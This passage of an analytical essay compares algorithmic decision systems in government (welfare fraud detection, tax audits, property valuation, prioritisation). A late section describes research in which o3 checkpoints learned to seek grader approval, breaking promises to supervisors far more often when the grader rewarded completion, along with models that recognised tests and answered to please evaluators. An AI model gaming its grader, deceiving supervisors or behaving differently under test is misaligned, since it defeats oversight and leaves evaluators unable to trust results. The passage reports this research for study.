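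It therefore matters how hard it is to contest a result. An easy appeal can limit the damage from a bad system, but it doesn't make the system accurate. Defendants in Dane County had lawyers who received the score along with the commissioner, yet the score did no measurable good. Travellers to Greece could hardly question their selection, but a mistake meant only an unnecessary swab.

Dedyaev compares six American welfare systems and concludes that the most important question is who bears the consequences of a false alarm. Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people, who bore the consequences themselves. Los Angeles County uses predictions to identify people at risk of losing their homes and offer them help. If it picks the wrong person, the county wastes some money. Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme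 has substantially reduced homelessness.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agency gains G from each correct accusation and bears a cost c for each false one. If p is the chance that the accusation is correct, making it pays the agency whenever

p > c / (G + c).

If an agency gains $1,000 from each correct accusation and a false one costs it $10 in postage and staff time, it gains on average by accusing anyone with more than about a 1% chance of owing money. If it also had to compensate the people it wrongly accused, so that each false accusation cost it $1,000, the threshold would be 50%.

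Dedyaev also argues that welfare systems shift towards control more easily than they shift back towards help. Recovered money appears in the current budget, while prevented crises are hard to count. One administrative decision activated Michigan's system, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Six cases can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is. Greece retired its testing system without resistance, perhaps because nobody's budget depended on it.

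### Who gains from a wrong target

Robodebt is the clearest case of a target that suited the people who set it, since averaging produced the savings ministers had promised. In China, by contrast, the central government, which automated the monitors, wanted accurate figures from the cities it was judging.

Self-interest does not explain every failure. Nobody had an obvious reason to want a bad audit score in Senegal, a bad schedule in Peru or a bad risk score in Dane County. San Francisco's departments had an interest in abolishing reports about their own work, but most of the process seems to have gone well because elected supervisors could restore the reports they wanted.

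The systems that failed without serving anyone's interests did much less harm than the failed systems that did serve someone's. Dane County's score changed almost nothing, and Peru's agency may have finished somewhat fewer cases on time. Ground truth, a good target and a lack of soft information seem to affect whether software decides better than officials. Easy appeals and designers with no stake in the outcome seem to matter more for how much harm a bad system does before someone stops it.

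### Support or replacement?

The results from Dakar and Colorado conflict less than they appear to. In Dakar, software alone valued property far better than officials alone, but the officials never saw the software's values, so nobody knows what they would have done with them. In Colorado, simulated decisions by the score alone looked somewhat worse than those of teams who could see it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the score never made actual decisions alone.

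An official who sees a good estimate could simply accept it, so in principle she need never do worse than the software. She does better if she knows something extra and gives it the right weight. Suppose the formula and the official both make unbiased errors that are unrelated to each other, with variances v_F and v_O. The most accurate average of their estimates gives the official's judgment a weight of

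w = v_F / (v_F + v_O).

If her typical error is twice the formula's, v_O is four times v_F and the best weight for her judgment is 20%. The combined estimate then has 20% less variance than the formula alone. But if she gives her own view equal weight, the variance is 25% higher than the formula's, and the agency would do better using the formula alone.

Dakar's officials were probably in a similar position. Their average error was about twice the formula's, and their errors were biased in one direction for expensive houses, which makes their judgment worth even less than the calculation suggests. In Colorado, the main extra information workers had was the new allegation, and state law gave them some guidance on how heavily to weigh it.

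The cases also involve different kinds of decisions. A licensed assessor can say what a house would rent for, but whether to investigate a family depends on how much good a visit would do and how much intrusion is justified, neither of which the Colorado score predicted.

Some results still lack a good explanation. Commissioners in Dane County had the lawyers' arguments as well as the score, but the combination did not improve their decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a recommendation of the programme likely to help each jobseeker most. The effect of acting is a better target than risk, yet the caseworkers largely ignored the advice. The same review cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. This may be because an advising programme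 gives staff something definite to do with a prediction, but the two trials differ too much for us to be sure.

In Dakar, officials' visits seemed to help with cheap homes. A direct test of whether the formula works better as support for officials or as a replacement for them would involve giving officials the formula's estimated value for these homes and letting them change it.

### How much does better ranking achieve?

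Most of these systems ration something scarce, such as audits or visits. An agency could instead spend the money for such a system on more audits or visits. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options. If an agency can reach fewer people than are in serious need, then even with a perfect ranking, the share of those in need whom it reaches is only the number it can reach divided by the number in need. An agency that can reach 1% of people when 15% need help will miss at least 93% of those in need.

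With an imperfect model, V also depends on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The researchers compare equal small improvements in capacity and prediction:

PAR = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)].

If this prediction-access ratio is 3, one more percentage point of capacity does three times as much good as one more point of R². The agency should then add capacity unless a point of capacity costs more than three times as much as a point of R². Assuming that outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, the researchers prove that for small improvements the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. Better prediction matters most when an agency has almost no model or a nearly perfect one.

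Records of German jobseekers gave similar results. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and the model's R² was 0.15. An agency that reached the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that reached the top 25% would find 56%. It would have to reach about 40% to find three-quarters of them. A decision tree small enough to print on one page did only slightly worse than the complex model.

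This is a strong argument against perfecting a score when nobody has time to act on it. But it assumes that reaching someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for job advice but not for a tax audit or a child protection investigation, where a good ranking also spares people from being investigated needlessly. The argument also depends on how hard it is to add capacity. Greece could not buy more laboratory capacity for months. Random testing in the peak season would have required about 85% more tests to find as many infections, or nearly 14,000 a day instead of 7,500.

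In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) accept that no general rule will suit every agency, and offer tools that let an agency compare investments using its own data. They cite research in which early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting individual students' risk. They also cite a study in which outreach to prevent evictions worked much better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

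Moon and Guha (2026) raise a different objection to ranking in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. They show that serving people strictly in order of priority can produce very large relative gaps between groups as resources shrink, even if nobody discriminates within a priority category.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for housing, and the top category contains 40 from A and 10 from B. The city houses the top category first and draws lots whenever it cannot house everyone in a category. With 125 homes, it can expect to house 70% of group A and 55% of group B. With 25 homes, the figures are 20% and 5%. The gap is 15 percentage points both times, but reducing the number of homes from 125 to 25 raises a group A member's chance of getting a home from about 1.3 times that of a group B member to four times.

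Moon and Guha compare housing categories of people in order of priority with giving each category a fixed share of places. In their example, based on a large North American city's shelter population, families come before single adults and the city can house 5% of people. Under this priority order, refugees have a 26% higher chance of housing than others. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults cuts the difference to 13%.

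The ratio probably describes how unfair a queue feels to the people at the back, but it does not show that the city housed the wrong people. If group A has four times as many urgent cases, a smaller ratio would leave some people in urgent need without a home. The objection is stronger when the ranking is skewed. The IRS audits so few people that a modest bias in who ranks highest can multiply one group's chance of an audit.

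### Failures that leaders do not see

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI can also make failures less visible without making them rarer. A leader keeps the formal right to decide, but much of the practical power shifts to the software that selects documents, summarises them and drafts the decision. Niu takes the idea from imperial China, whose emperors could not read every report. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and came to determine which reports the emperor saw first, which let them influence policy without forging anything. Similarly, a minister who reads only a summary of public comments may never learn of an important comment that the summary left out.

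Niu's statistical test offers only weak support. It uses data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, including whether a public database recorded any AI incident in each country each year. A 0.1 rise in a country's online public services score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with about a 10 percentage point lower chance of a recorded incident the following year. But the standard error is half as large as the estimate, and a stricter version of the test uses only six countries. The database draws on public sources such as news reports, so it measures what the public learned, not what leaders saw. Online services are also a poor measure of how much governments rely on AI advice. Niu concedes that fewer recorded incidents could simply mean safer systems.

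The cases give the idea mixed support. Niu cites Robodebt as an example, but software did not hide that scheme's failures from senior officials, who ignored or concealed repeated warnings. In China, automation made local failures more visible to the centre. The IRS case fits better, because the agency held no data on race, so outside researchers had to estimate the racial gap. The San Francisco case partly fits, because one supervisor used a chatbot to understand a bill that software had helped to produce.

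The danger therefore seems greatest where software controls what leaders read, as language models can, and smaller where it adds a number to a file that someone reads anyway. Among other remedies, Niu suggests recording which documents a system found but left out, and why. Reviewers could then notice if, for example, the system regularly dropped objections from small firms. An official could instead read a random sample of the originals before seeing the summary, which would take less work.

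### What carries over to language models

Language models can read a caller's account or an inspector's notes, which weakens the case for relying on officials' soft information. They still cannot use what nobody wrote down, such as how a parent behaved at the door. A more capable model does little to stop an agency from choosing a bad target or refusing appeals.

A language model can also learn a proxy that its developers did not choose. The IRS's choice to look for overclaimed credits was a human decision that an auditor could find in its documents. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training language models, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even where its developers want something else. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the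 model's behaviour looks the same whether or not it has learned this proxy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the difference. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

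An earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favor what the grader rewarded more often, although the trend varied from test to test.

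This is good evidence that training can create such a tendency, but it doesn't show how common the tendency is in the models that agencies use. OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, and o3 is now an old model. But the result weakens Coglianese and Lai's suggestion that software may be a more faithful agent than an official, because operators could define the right objective and still get a model that pursues the grader's approval.

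It also makes ordinary testing less reassuring. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would prefer. An agency would learn more by checking randomly chosen real cases after the decision, using evidence the model did not help produce.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, more people will die if humans stay in control, and they cite self-driving cars as an example.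 The article also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions were worse as a result.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political positioning, since they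 were building much the same products. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

The two sides' stated positions are fairly close, but Amodei's distinction is harder to apply in public administration than it sounds. Valuing a house is a task, and a government that insists on human judgment for it may undertax villas. Calculating a debt is also a task, but Robodebt made it an exercise of power by requiring people to disprove the result. Whether delegating a task lets software govern depends on who sets the target and whether people can challenge the results and take the task back.

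Supporters of delegation are right that human control has victims too. When Chinese officials understated pollution, for example, residents probably protected themselves too little. But the comparison with cars works only if everyone can see which driver is safer. Crashes are easy to count, while a wrongly refused benefit or a child left in danger may never be recorded. Michigan's nine-year reversal also supports the critics' worry that a government may find it hard to take a decision back.

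Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that many AI leaders, and some of their strongest critics, pay too little attention to institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay drugs that AI helped to discover, for example, they think the next question is how to make trials faster.

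Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reach a related conclusion in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations between people, and doubt that AI will produce a bureaucracy without humans. Their description of language models as loosely approximating human reasoning looks too dismissive after the mathematical breakthroughs that Mills mentions, but their point about institutions does not depend on it.

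San Francisco fits Kapoor and colleagues' view well, because software made the search quick but the repeal took more than a year. Senegal's audits fit too, since scoring cases did not ensure that inspectors pursued them. Greece and Australia are harder to explain this way. Greece was targeting tests at its borders within weeks of reopening them, and the Australian department had multiplied its reviews about 18 months after Cabinet approved the plan. Organisations can evidently change quickly when their leaders want them to, even when the change is unwise. If better AI allows leaders to promise larger savings, the fastest changes may come in programmes like Robodebt, where the people affected have the least power to object.
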